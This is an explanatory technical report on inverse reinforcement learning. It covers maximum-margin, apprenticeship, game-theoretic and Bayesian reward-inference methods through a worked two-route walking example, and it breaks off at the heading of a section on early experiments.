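# Inverse reinforcement learning: the foundational methods and their limits with complex rewards

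## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The name also covers the methods for solving it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer writes a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each situation or move, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL instead starts with behaviour, usually recordings of a person, an animal or a machine, and infers the reward function from it.

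One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that rewards are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into dense motorway traffic. A designer might award +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for each action that takes it further away. This reward would make the car match the traffic's speed but not leave a safe gap, and the designer has to weigh each added term against the existing ones. Jordan Alexander similarly points out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) that somebody would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Recordings of competent drivers are easier to obtain. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that a car maker can collect them from its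 own customers.

In a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. He had several uses in mind. The reward functions of people and animals cannot be observed, so scientists modelling their behaviour computationally have to infer them. A machine could learn a task from demonstrations by first inferring the demonstrator's reward. An observer who already knows which factors matter to an agent, such as speed and expense, could infer the rate at which the agent trades one for the other.

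Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) developed working procedures for this question in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that the reward, rather than the behaviour itself, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of a robot learning from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. Behaviour cloning, which trains a program to copy the expert's action in each situation, teaches the robot to turn right at a certain junction but gives it little guidance at a junction the expert never visited. If the robot instead learns that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere on the map. How widely this approach works is an open question. The rest of this report tests a 2022 claim that IRL cannot robustly handle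 sufficiently complex rewards in sufficiently complex environments.

### The environment and its vocabulary

Most work on IRL models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An MDP also has a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state, or to each combination of state, action and next state.

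The last component is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its full value. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, which causes no problems as long as the task ends.

A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that an agent following it can expect to collect from the start:

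V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the states and actions at successive steps, and E is the average over the randomness in both the environment and the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. The difference between two actions' Q-values is how much the agent loses by choosing the worse one, so methods use Q-values whenever they have to judge how bad a mistake is.

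Planning, the forward problem, means computing a good policy for a known reward. IRL is the inverse problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. The learner knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but not the reward function. It also has demonstrations, which are trajectories recording the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. In idealised versions, the learner has the agent's whole policy. The observed agent is conventionally called "the expert", whether or not it acts well.

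The task is then to find the reward function that best explains the demonstrations. This requires a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns the expert's reward into the expert's behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) makes this model an explicit part of the problem. The simplest model assumes that the expert's policy is optimal, while others allow for mistakes. Without a behavioural model, a learner could not infer the reward from the demonstrations, because any behaviour would be compatible with any reward.

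### Rewards built from features

An MDP with a million states has a million separate rewards to find, and a few recorded trajectories cannot settle them one by one. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward depends on a handful of features. A feature is any number that someone can compute from a state and action: speed, height above ground, distance to the nearest pedestrian. Stack the features into a list φ, give each a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum

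R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a)

where the dot means "multiply each weight by its feature and add up". Only the weights remain unknown. The features themselves may be as intricate as the designer likes, so "linear" refers to the way they combine and puts no limit on what they measure.

For example, a walker goes home each day by one of two routes. Route A takes two steps, one of them through mud, and route B takes four dry steps. Each step reduces the reward by w1, each muddy step reduces it by a further w2, and there is no discounting. Over ten days the walker takes route B nine times and route A once. In the corresponding MDP, the walker has a choice only at the fork where the routes part. The two features are "a step" and "a muddy step", and their reward weights are −w1 and −w2.

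| | Steps | Muddy steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 2 | 1 | −2·w1 − w2 |
| Route B | 4 | 0 | −4·w1 |
| The walker's average day | 3.8 | 0.1 | −3.8·w1 − 0.1·w2 |

Route B is better exactly when −4·w1 > −2·w1 − w2, which simplifies to w2 > 2·w1. The walker should therefore go round if one muddy step is worse than two extra dry ones.

The middle columns of the table hold what the literature calls feature expectations, written μ(π): the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy. They matter because of a short piece of algebra. Put the linear reward into the definition of value, and the weights, which are the same at every step, come out in front:

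V(π) = E[ w·φ(s₀, a₀) + γ·w·φ(s₁, a₁) + … ] = w·E[ φ(s₀, a₀) + γ·φ(s₁, a₁) + … ] = w·μ(π)

The value of a policy is therefore the weighted sum of its feature expectations, and it depends on nothing else about the policy. The last column of the table is calculated this way. A learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations without knowing the weights, by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories. Applying this method to ten days of records gives the walker's 3.8 steps and 0.1 muddy steps.

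Gleave and Toyer point out that any policy with the same feature expectations as the expert earns the same reward as the expert under the true weights, whatever those weights are, because a policy's reward is the weights times its feature expectations. A learner can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing what the expert wanted. This assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

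### The zero reward

Suppose the expert is optimal. Then the true weights must satisfy

w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(π) for every policy π

and it looks as though a learner need only search for weights that pass this test. Weights of zero pass it. If every step and every muddy step costs the walker nothing, both routes have value 0, neither beats the other, and going by A, by B or by any mixture is optimal. The same holds in every MDP: under a reward that is zero everywhere, no behaviour is better than any other, so whatever the expert did was optimal.

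Ng and Russell identified degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards that make the same policy optimal, as a key issue in every version of the problem they treated. The zero reward is the simplest example. Degeneracy remains an issue in recent work. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) poses the problem as a search for weights whose optimal policy has the expert's feature expectations, and notes that an all-zero reward can also explain the behaviour.

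Collecting more demonstrations does not identify a single reward, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with all possible demonstrations. Each method therefore needs an extra rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, and the classic methods differ mainly in this rule. Maximum-margin methods choose a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores clearly higher than the alternatives. Bayesian methods spread probability over many rewards. Maximum-entropy methods choose the distribution over behaviour with the fewest assumptions beyond the data. The designer supplies the rule because the demonstrations do not determine it, so learners with different rules may infer different rewards from the same demonstrations.

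### Guess, plan, compare, adjust

Although these rules differ, most of the methods follow the same steps, which Arora and Doshi set out as a template. The learner starts with a guess at the weights and plans by computing the best policy under that guess. It compares this policy with the demonstrations, often through their feature expectations, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. It then repeats the process from the planning step until the difference is small enough.

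For the walker, let the first guess be w1 = 1 and w2 = 1. Route A then has a penalty of 3 and route B has a penalty of 4, so planning gives route A, with 2 steps and 1 muddy step. The demonstrations average 3.8 steps and 0.1 muddy steps. The planned walk has too much mud, so the learner raises the mud penalty w2, say to 3. Route A's penalty is now 5, so planning gives route B, with 4 steps and no muddy steps. These totals are close to the demonstration averages, so a learner with a loose tolerance stops here.

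A learner with a strict tolerance cannot stop, because on either side of w2 = 2·w1 the best plan sends the walker the same way every day. The average number of steps therefore jumps from 2 to 4 and never equals the observed 3.8. To reproduce the nine-in-ten split, the learner needs a policy that mixes the routes, and under these costs a mixture is optimal only at the exact tie. Methods that model the expert's behaviour as partly random avoid the jump.

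The planning step also takes the most computation. At a fork with two routes, it only requires comparing two sums, but in a large environment it is a full reinforcement-learning problem that the loop has to solve, at least roughly, every time the weights change.

### Three aims

People use IRL for different purposes. Some want to recover the expert's actual reward, up to differences that do not matter for the intended use (reward recovery). Some want to use the demonstrations to obtain a policy that performs well (apprenticeship learning). Others want only to predict what the expert will do next. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes imitating an expert from finding out what the expert wants. The inferred preferences must be the expert's real ones only for the second purpose, since for imitation it is enough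 that they help.

The best-known applications fall mostly under the second and third aims. Arora and Doshi describe a project that inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. The prediction projects they list include forecasts of taxi routes and a system for slipping through a guarded perimeter, which had to anticipate the patrollers' movements but had no need to imitate them.

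Success at one aim does not guarantee success at the others, as the walker example shows. Anyone who counts the days can predict route B with 90% confidence without inferring a reward. In apprenticeship, a robot could take route B every day. If mud really is worse than two dry steps, the robot does better than the walker, who mistakenly takes the other route one day in ten, and nobody needs to know how much worse mud is. But because the robot never makes that mistake, its behaviour is a slightly poor forecast of the walker's. Arora and Doshi warn that a learned reward may likewise lead to policies that do not fully reproduce the observed trajectories, even where it generalises better.

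If a landslide lengthens route B to six steps, it remains the better route only if w2 is greater than 4·w1. A learner that had inferred w2 = 3·w1 now chooses the route through the mud, while one that had inferred w2 = 10·w1 chooses the long way round, although both chose the same route before the landslide. Using a reward learned in one environment to plan in another is called transfer, and a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour in the first environment may not be enough for it. Transfer is often needed in practice. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of demonstrations made in a simulator for a robot that must work in the real world, where carrying over the expert's policy can fail.

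In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) present an algorithm that produces a policy that performs close to the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function". Whether IRL works therefore depends on whether the aim is to match the expert's performance or to recover the expert's reward.

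### What the standard set-up takes for granted

The classic formulation assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and sees every state and action in the demonstrations without error. It also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the expert's choice, that the expert is optimal or nearly so, and that the learner has been given the right features. Without these assumptions, inference quickly goes wrong even in the two-route example. Later methods relax some of them.

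If the learner's model has route B taking three steps instead of four, it will infer from the walker's preference only that w2 is greater than w1, and may settle on a penalty for mud that is too low to justify the real walk. If the mud had frozen on the one day the walker took route A, and the walker could see this but the learner could not observe it, then the apparent slip was a sensible decision. Leaving mud out of the features causes a worse error. The data then show a walker choosing four steps over two on nine days out of ten. A penalty of zero per step makes the two routes equally good, so only a positive reward per step makes the longer route better. A learner searching for a reward under which route B is better will therefore infer that the walker enjoys walking. Nothing in the data contradicts this inference, and on a map with no mud the learner will recommend the longest way home.

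The assumption about the expert's skill affects the inferred reward as much as any of these. If an expert who never errs uses both routes, the routes must be equally good, so w2 must equal 2·w1. If we allow the expert occasional mistakes, any w2 above 2·w1 is consistent with the behaviour.

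## Maximum-margin methods

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell started with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy and that policy is optimal. They worked out which rewards make that policy optimal, then chose the one that most clearly separates the expert's actions from the alternatives. This separation is the margin, and the methods in this section all look for a reward that makes some form of it wide.

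### When a known policy is optimal

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. Let a1 stand for whatever action the expert takes in each state. For every action a, let P_a be a table whose row i holds the chances of moving from state i to each state when the agent takes a. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive Ng and Russell's condition from these ingredients. The value of following the expert's policy from each state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever a1 leads:

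V = R + γ·P_a1·V, and therefore V = (I − γ·P_a1)^(-1) R

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists when γ is below 1. It equals I + γ·P_a1 + γ²·P_a1² + …, so each row gives the expected discounted number of visits to every state from one starting state.

A policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in any state would help. The states that a1 leads to must therefore be worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to, which means P_a1·V ≥ P_a·V in every row. Substituting the expression for V gives the condition:

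(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γ·P_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The learner knows everything here except R. The condition is thus a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and each alternative action.

For example, suppose a flat has a kitchen and a hall, and an agent in either room can stay or move to the other. If the agent always goes to the kitchen and stays there, both inequalities reduce to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall). Kitchen and hall rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, as do 1 and 0.99, −5 and −6, and 0 and 0.

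*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the condition geometrically. Each inequality restricts the solutions to one side of a hyperplane through zero. A reward that is equal in every state is always a solution, as Zhu and colleagues note, because it makes every policy optimal. There may be infinitely many other solutions, forming a wedge, as in the example of the flat, or there may be none. In borderline problems, some non-constant rewards fit, but they always leave another action tied with the expert's. If the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data in these problems, a tiny error can eliminate every solution except the constant ones.

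### The reward with the widest gap

One way to exclude the zero reward is to require the expert's policy to be the only optimal one. This achieves little, as Skanda Vaidyanath explains in the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, since rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass. Ng and Russell instead added two preferences. They wanted the expert's action to beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and they wanted small rewards, ideally zero in most states. The result is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

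maximise Σᵢ min over a ≠ a1 of [(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γ·P_a1)^(-1) R]ᵢ − λ·Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

subject to the optimality condition and −Rmax ≤ Rᵢ ≤ Rmax

The first sum is the total gap, over all states i, between the expert's action and the next-best action. The second penalises large rewards, with a strength λ that the designer sets. Without the bound Rmax, the gaps could grow for ever, because doubling every reward doubles every gap.

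In the flat, the gap is R(kitchen) − R(hall) in both rooms, so the first sum is twice that difference. If λ is below 2, the program sets the kitchen to Rmax and the hall to −Rmax. If λ is above 2, it sets both to zero. Every problem has such a threshold, and Ng and Russell recommended a λ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that is not zero. But an agent that finds the kitchen only slightly nicer than the hall behaves exactly like one that hates the hall, and the program returns the same answer for both. The size of the preference comes from Rmax, which the designer picked. (Bayesian methods arrive at the same program by assuming a particular prior over rewards.)

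The program requires no planning because it evaluates only the expert's own policy. It took 1.65 seconds when Zhu and colleagues ran it on a 16×16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance that a move went in a random direction. The optimal policy for the inferred reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states; the rest are presumably ties, which the inequalities permit. The inferred and true rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical proportions and a random guess scores about 0. The recovery was good but not exact, even though the learner had the expert's optimal action in every state and the true transition probabilities.

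Experts who pursue conflicting goals in turn cause more trouble, because the program is then likely to return the zero reward. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a snake in a video game that chases one piece of food after another. They split the recording wherever the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each segment, which requires knowing where those changes occur.

Ng and Russell also treated environments with too many states to list. For these, they built the reward from features, checked the inequalities at a sample of states, and replaced the strict requirement with a penalty that counts any shortfall of the expert's action double. For a learner that has only recorded trajectories, they proposed a loop that starts with a random policy and looks for weights under which the expert earns more than that policy. The loop then computes a policy for those weights, adds it to the policies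 used for comparison, and repeats. Vaidyanath writes that it continues until "you are 'satisfied'". Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls this version not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

The original experiments were small. In the first, an agent crossed a 5×5 grid from the lower-left corner to the upper-right, with a 30% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The second used the mountain-car task, in which a car must reach the top of a hill and receives −1 per step until it does. The learner had to build this reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position. The third was a continuous version of the grid. The programmer Shaz-5 reimplemented all three in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and reports a reward close to the true one on the grid, one with the right structure for the car, and reasonable solutions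 on the continuous grid. These environments have at most two state variables, and each true reward can be described in one sentence, so they provide little evidence about complex rewards.

### Performing as well as the expert

Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but changed its aim from finding the reward to finding a good policy. Policies with identical feature expectations earn identical rewards, and a near match is nearly as good. For any weights w of length at most 1,

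|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. A learner whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's therefore performs within ε of the expert, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
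3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise plan for these weights, add the resulting policy to the collection and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, there are no weights of length at most 1 under which the expert outperforms every policy in the collection by more than ε. This includes the true weights, so at least one policy performs within ε of the expert under the true reward, but the learner cannot identify which one. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's.

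Step 2 performs the same calculation as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. One group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the policies found so far. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler projection version, which tracks a single point, the feature expectations of a mixture of past policies. The weights point from there towards the expert's feature expectations. After each round of planning, the learner draws a line from its current point to the new policy's feature expectations and moves to the place on that line closest to the expert's.

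For a fixed accuracy, both versions need a number of rounds that grows at most like k·log k, where k is the number of features. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of states does not appear in this formula, because the learner uses the demonstrations only to estimate k averages. The number of samples that an average needs depends on how much the quantity varies from one trajectory to the next, and a larger map does not by itself increase that variation. With ten features, a 95% chance of success and an error of at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives about 12,000 trajectories. With twenty features it gives about 27,000, whether the environment has a hundred states or a billion. The planning in step 4 does become harder as the number of states grows.

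In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128×128 grid of 16,384 states, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. A few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance. A learner that copied the expert in familiar states and moved at random elsewhere needed many more. The test favoured the method in that the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner had. When the true reward is not such a sum, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error in representing the reward with those features.

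The second experiment used a driving simulator with 15 features, covering the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful to deliberately crashing into other cars. After 30 rounds, they inspected the resulting policies and picked one for each style. The learned policies resembled the demonstrations. In the "nasty" style, for example, the car spent about 12% of the time in collision during the demonstration and 13% under the learned policy.

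Most of the learned weights made intuitive sense, although the theory guarantees nothing about them. But in the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, and the learned weights included a small positive reward for collisions. The collisions were a side effect of staying in the lane, not a goal, but matching feature expectations does not distinguish between the two.

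The learned weights have nevertheless proved useful in new environments. In slides on Abbeel and Ng's method, Kathy Ge describes a later project with a four-legged robot whose reward traded off 25 features. The teacher marked about 20 good footholds on a simple practice board, and the researchers used the learned reward to plan paths across new terrain.

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) presents a method intended mainly for planning on unseen maps. The method learns from examples on several maps at once and requires a wider margin over paths that differ more from the teacher's, so a path that strays by one square need only score slightly worse. It allows some violations of these margins but penalises them. After training on a single example path on a satellite image, the planner followed roads in another region. A different example led it to keep to the trees.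 Ratliff and colleagues aimed to reproduce the teacher's behaviour and did not assume that the teacher was maximising a reward.

### Doing better than a poor expert

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations also matches the expert's mistakes. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee works in both directions, since the learner does almost as well as the expert and almost as badly. They recast the problem as a game between two players. One chooses a policy π, possibly a random mixture, and the other chooses the weights that make this policy look worst beside the expert:

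v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)]

The weights must be non-negative and add up to one. The value v* cannot be negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem it is the same if the weights are chosen first, and the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive and the learner outperforms the expert whatever the true weights are.

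To solve the game, the learner starts with equal weights and computes a policy for them. It then reduces each feature's weight according to how well the new policy does on that feature relative to the expert, so that the next round concentrates on the features where the policy lags. The result is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds grows as log k, compared with k·log k for the earlier method.

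The improvement depends on the assumption that no weight is negative. The designer therefore has to define each feature so that more of it is never worse, for example by counting avoided collisions rather than collisions. If the designer is unsure about a feature, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Any departure from the expert on that feature then scores worse than the expert on one of the two. If the designer does this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the learner goes back to imitation.

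In their driving simulator, a "bad" expert drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's projection method reproduced both figures exactly. The game-playing learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. This is better driving by the designer's standards, but if the expert wanted to crash, the learner failed by the expert's reward, because the assumed signs of the reward weights excluded that preference.

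Knowing only the signs also leaves many mistakes uncorrected. The walker averages 3.8 steps and 0.1 muddy steps a day. No mixture of the two routes lowers both averages, so v* is zero and the game cannot show that the muddy day was a mistake. Suppose instead that the walker got lost that day and took six steps, three of them through mud. The averages would then be 4.2 and 0.3, and taking route B every day would lower both.

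### The widest margin on the two routes

Now take route B as the expert's policy and ignore the odd muddy day. With a penalty of w1 per step and a further w2 per muddy step, route B beats route A by

w2 − 2·w1

Abbeel and Ng's rule allows any weight vector of length at most 1. The margin grows fastest in the direction (−2, 1), and dividing that vector by its length, √5, gives w = (−0.894, 0.447) with a margin of 2.236. The penalty for a step is negative, so this reward treats each step as a benefit. Route B has more steps and less mud than route A, and maximizing the margin rewards both differences, even though the walker took the extra steps only to avoid the mud.

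Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, as in Syed and Schapire's game, excludes that answer. The margin becomes 1 − 3·w1, which is widest at w = (0, 1), where the reward depends only on mud and steps carry no penalty.

Suppose the true penalties are 1 per step and a further 3 for mud. Rescaled to sum to one, they are (0.25, 0.75), with a margin of 0.25, a quarter of the widest available. A maximum-margin rule does not select the true reward because the walker's decision was fairly close, and the rule favors rewards that make every decision clear-cut.

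The result is still perfect as apprenticeship learning. If Abbeel and Ng's loop starts with route A, it finds the weights (−0.894, 0.447), plans route B, matches the expert exactly and stops. The weights (0, 1) also lead to route B. But if a landslide lengthens route B to six steps, the true penalties are 6 for route B and 5 for route A, so the walker would now go through the mud. Both learned rewards would still send a robot on the detour, even if it took a hundred steps. On a map with loops, a robot that earns reward for every step would never go home. Ratliff and colleagues prevent endless walks by keeping every cost positive, but this does not determine the size of the cost per step. The guarantee of near-expert performance holds on the map where the walker gave the demonstrations, and the learner can satisfy it there without recovering the walker's reward.

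## Bayesian methods

A maximum-margin learner commits to one reward and drops all the others that fit. Bayesian methods keep every candidate and give each one a probability. The learner starts with a prior, which is the probability of each reward before it has seen any behaviour, and uses Bayes' theorem to turn it into a posterior:

P(R | demonstrations) = P(demonstrations | R) · P(R) / P(demonstrations)

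The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability that an expert with reward R would have produced the demonstrated behavior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to treat IRL as Bayesian inference. They motivate the approach with a four-state example in which a high reward in any one of three states would explain the same policy, so a single estimate of the reward leaves out most of what the learner knows.

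### How likely is the behaviour?

Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the expert. The expert tries to maximise total reward, and does not, for instance, take random actions in order to explore. The expert's policy is also stationary, so each choice depends only on the current state and not on the date or on earlier choices. Stationarity lets the learner multiply the probabilities of the separate choices together. For a single choice, they make the probability of an action grow exponentially with its Q-value:

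P(a | s, R) = exp(α·Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α·Q*(s, b, R))

Q* is the Q-value when the expert acts optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all actions b available in that state. Researchers call this model of behaviour Boltzmann rationality. The parameter α represents confidence in the expert's skill. At α = 0, the expert picks actions at random. As α grows, mistakes become rarer, and those with the lowest Q-values decline fastest.

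For the walker, route B is better than route A by w2 − 2·w1, so the formula gives the probability of taking route B as 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(w2 − 2·w1))). Suppose the learner considers only three pairs of values for (w1, w2), gives them equal prior probability, and observes the same ten days, with nine trips by route B and one by route A.

| Costs (w1, w2) | Advantage of route B | Chance of route B, α = 1 | Likelihood of the ten days, α = 1 | Posterior, α = 1 | Posterior, α = 0.5 |
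|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | 27% | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 73% | 0.016 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| (1, 5) | 3 | 95% | 0.031 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The likelihood for (1, 3), for example, is 0.73⁹ × 0.27. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all three gives the posterior. The costs (1, 1) are almost impossible because they make the walker wrong on nine days out of ten, but the other two pairs remain plausible.

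Halving α raises the probability of (1, 5) from 0.66 to 0.85, because an error-prone walker who still takes route B nine times out of ten must strongly dislike the mud. The best-fitting advantage for route B is ln 9 / α, which is 2.2 at α = 1 and 4.4 at α = 0.5. The behaviour determines only the product of α and the advantage, so the learner needs another source for α. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a known parameter. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, generalise the approach so that the learner infers the expert's policy together with the preferences.

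### Priors

The prior encodes what the designer knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer knows only that rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax. Gaussian and Laplace priors peak at zero and suit environments where most states have negligible reward. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it fits a reward that is zero in nearly all states and large in a few.

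For planning problems, where a goal state has a high reward and most other states have low ones, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta prior. Its density is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), with x = r/Rmax, and is highest at the two ends of the range. Because the density is symmetric, the prior makes high rewards as likely as low ones, even though goal states are rare.

All of these treat the reward of each state as independent of the rest. The Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, links neighbouring states:

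P(R) ∝ exp(−J·Σ R(s)·R(s′) − H·Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. J sets how strongly their rewards are correlated, and H sets the general level of the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir used this prior for adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure while avoiding guards and traps. Two states that differ only in whether a door is locked are neighbours and probably have similar rewards, since the door stops mattering once the agent has the treasure. In these games the Ising prior gave significantly better estimates of the rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

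### The PolicyWalk sampler

The denominator in Bayes' theorem is the sum of likelihood times prior over every possible reward. With three candidates this is easy. With 1,000 states it is an integral over 1,000 dimensions, and each point in it requires planning. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the integral with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that wander through the candidates and, in the long run, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. An MCMC method needs only the ratio between the posteriors of two rewards, and the denominator cancels:

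P(R′ | D) / P(R | D) = [P(D | R′) · P(R′)] / [P(D | R) · P(R)]

where D stands for the demonstrations. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of reward vectors with spacing δ:

1. Pick a random reward vector R and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring vector R′ on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under R′. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, update the policy.
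4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D) / P(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R.
5. Return to step 2. After many rounds, average the rewards visited.

Step 3 saves most of the computation. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so checking the old policy is fast, and a small change in reward usually requires only a few steps of replanning. In the two-route example, a sampler at (1, 5) accepts a proposed move to (1, 3) about 52% of the time and always accepts the reverse move. It accepts about one in 3,000 proposed moves from (1, 3) to (1, 1).

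The sum over actions in the likelihood does not cancel, because it changes with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior combines all the normalising terms into one constant, which makes it easy to drop them all by mistake, whereas later papers write the sum out. Without the sum, the walker's posterior would put 87% on (1, 1) because mud has the lowest penalty there, even though route A is better under those penalties.

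PolicyWalk is practical only if it converges to the posterior quickly from a random start. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with N states and a uniform prior, it gets within an error ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N²·log(1/ε), provided Rmax is at most proportional to 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the optimal policy.

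Rescaling the rewards does, however, change the likelihood unless α changes too. If the walker's costs are divided by 1,000 and α stays at 1, the probability of route B under (1, 3) falls from 73% to 50.02%. The modelled walker then chooses almost at random, so ten days of records leave the posterior almost equal to the prior. Raising α a thousandfold would restore the original posterior, but the proof's bound on the number of sampling steps grows exponentially with α. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling mainly when the demonstrations have little effect on the posterior.

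### Choosing one reward or one policy

The two common choices for a single estimate of the reward are the posterior mean and the most probable reward, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ramachandran and Amir show that the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear program returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior. The logarithm of that prior is a constant minus a multiple of |R|, which matches the program's penalty on large rewards, so setting the penalty's strength λ amounts to choosing a prior.

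Planning once, with the posterior mean of the reward, is enough to choose a policy. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest average value and the lowest expected loss relative to the optimal policy for the true reward.

On the two routes at α = 1, the mean costs are w1 = 1 and w2 ≈ 4.3. With these means, after the landslide lengthens route B to six steps, route B costs 6 and route A costs 6.3, so the robot should still take route B. There is a 34% chance that this choice is wrong.

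The posterior mean of the rewards minimises expected loss, but its optimal policy can differ from the expert's. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows this with a chain of five states whose true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action usually moves right and the other jumps back to the first state. The expert always tries to move right, and the learner has to infer the rewards of the two end states. The optimal policy for the posterior mean jumps back in the first state, while the MAP estimate gives the expert's policy. The priors favour the MAP estimate because they peak exactly at the true rewards. But under a uniform prior, the MAP estimate still gives the expert's policy, while the posterior mean gives the wrong action in two states.

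Choi and Kim also showed that, with suitable likelihoods, several older methods are equivalent to MAP estimation. Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method corresponds to a uniform prior, and a simplified version of Ratliff and colleagues' maximum margin planning corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

### Early experiments

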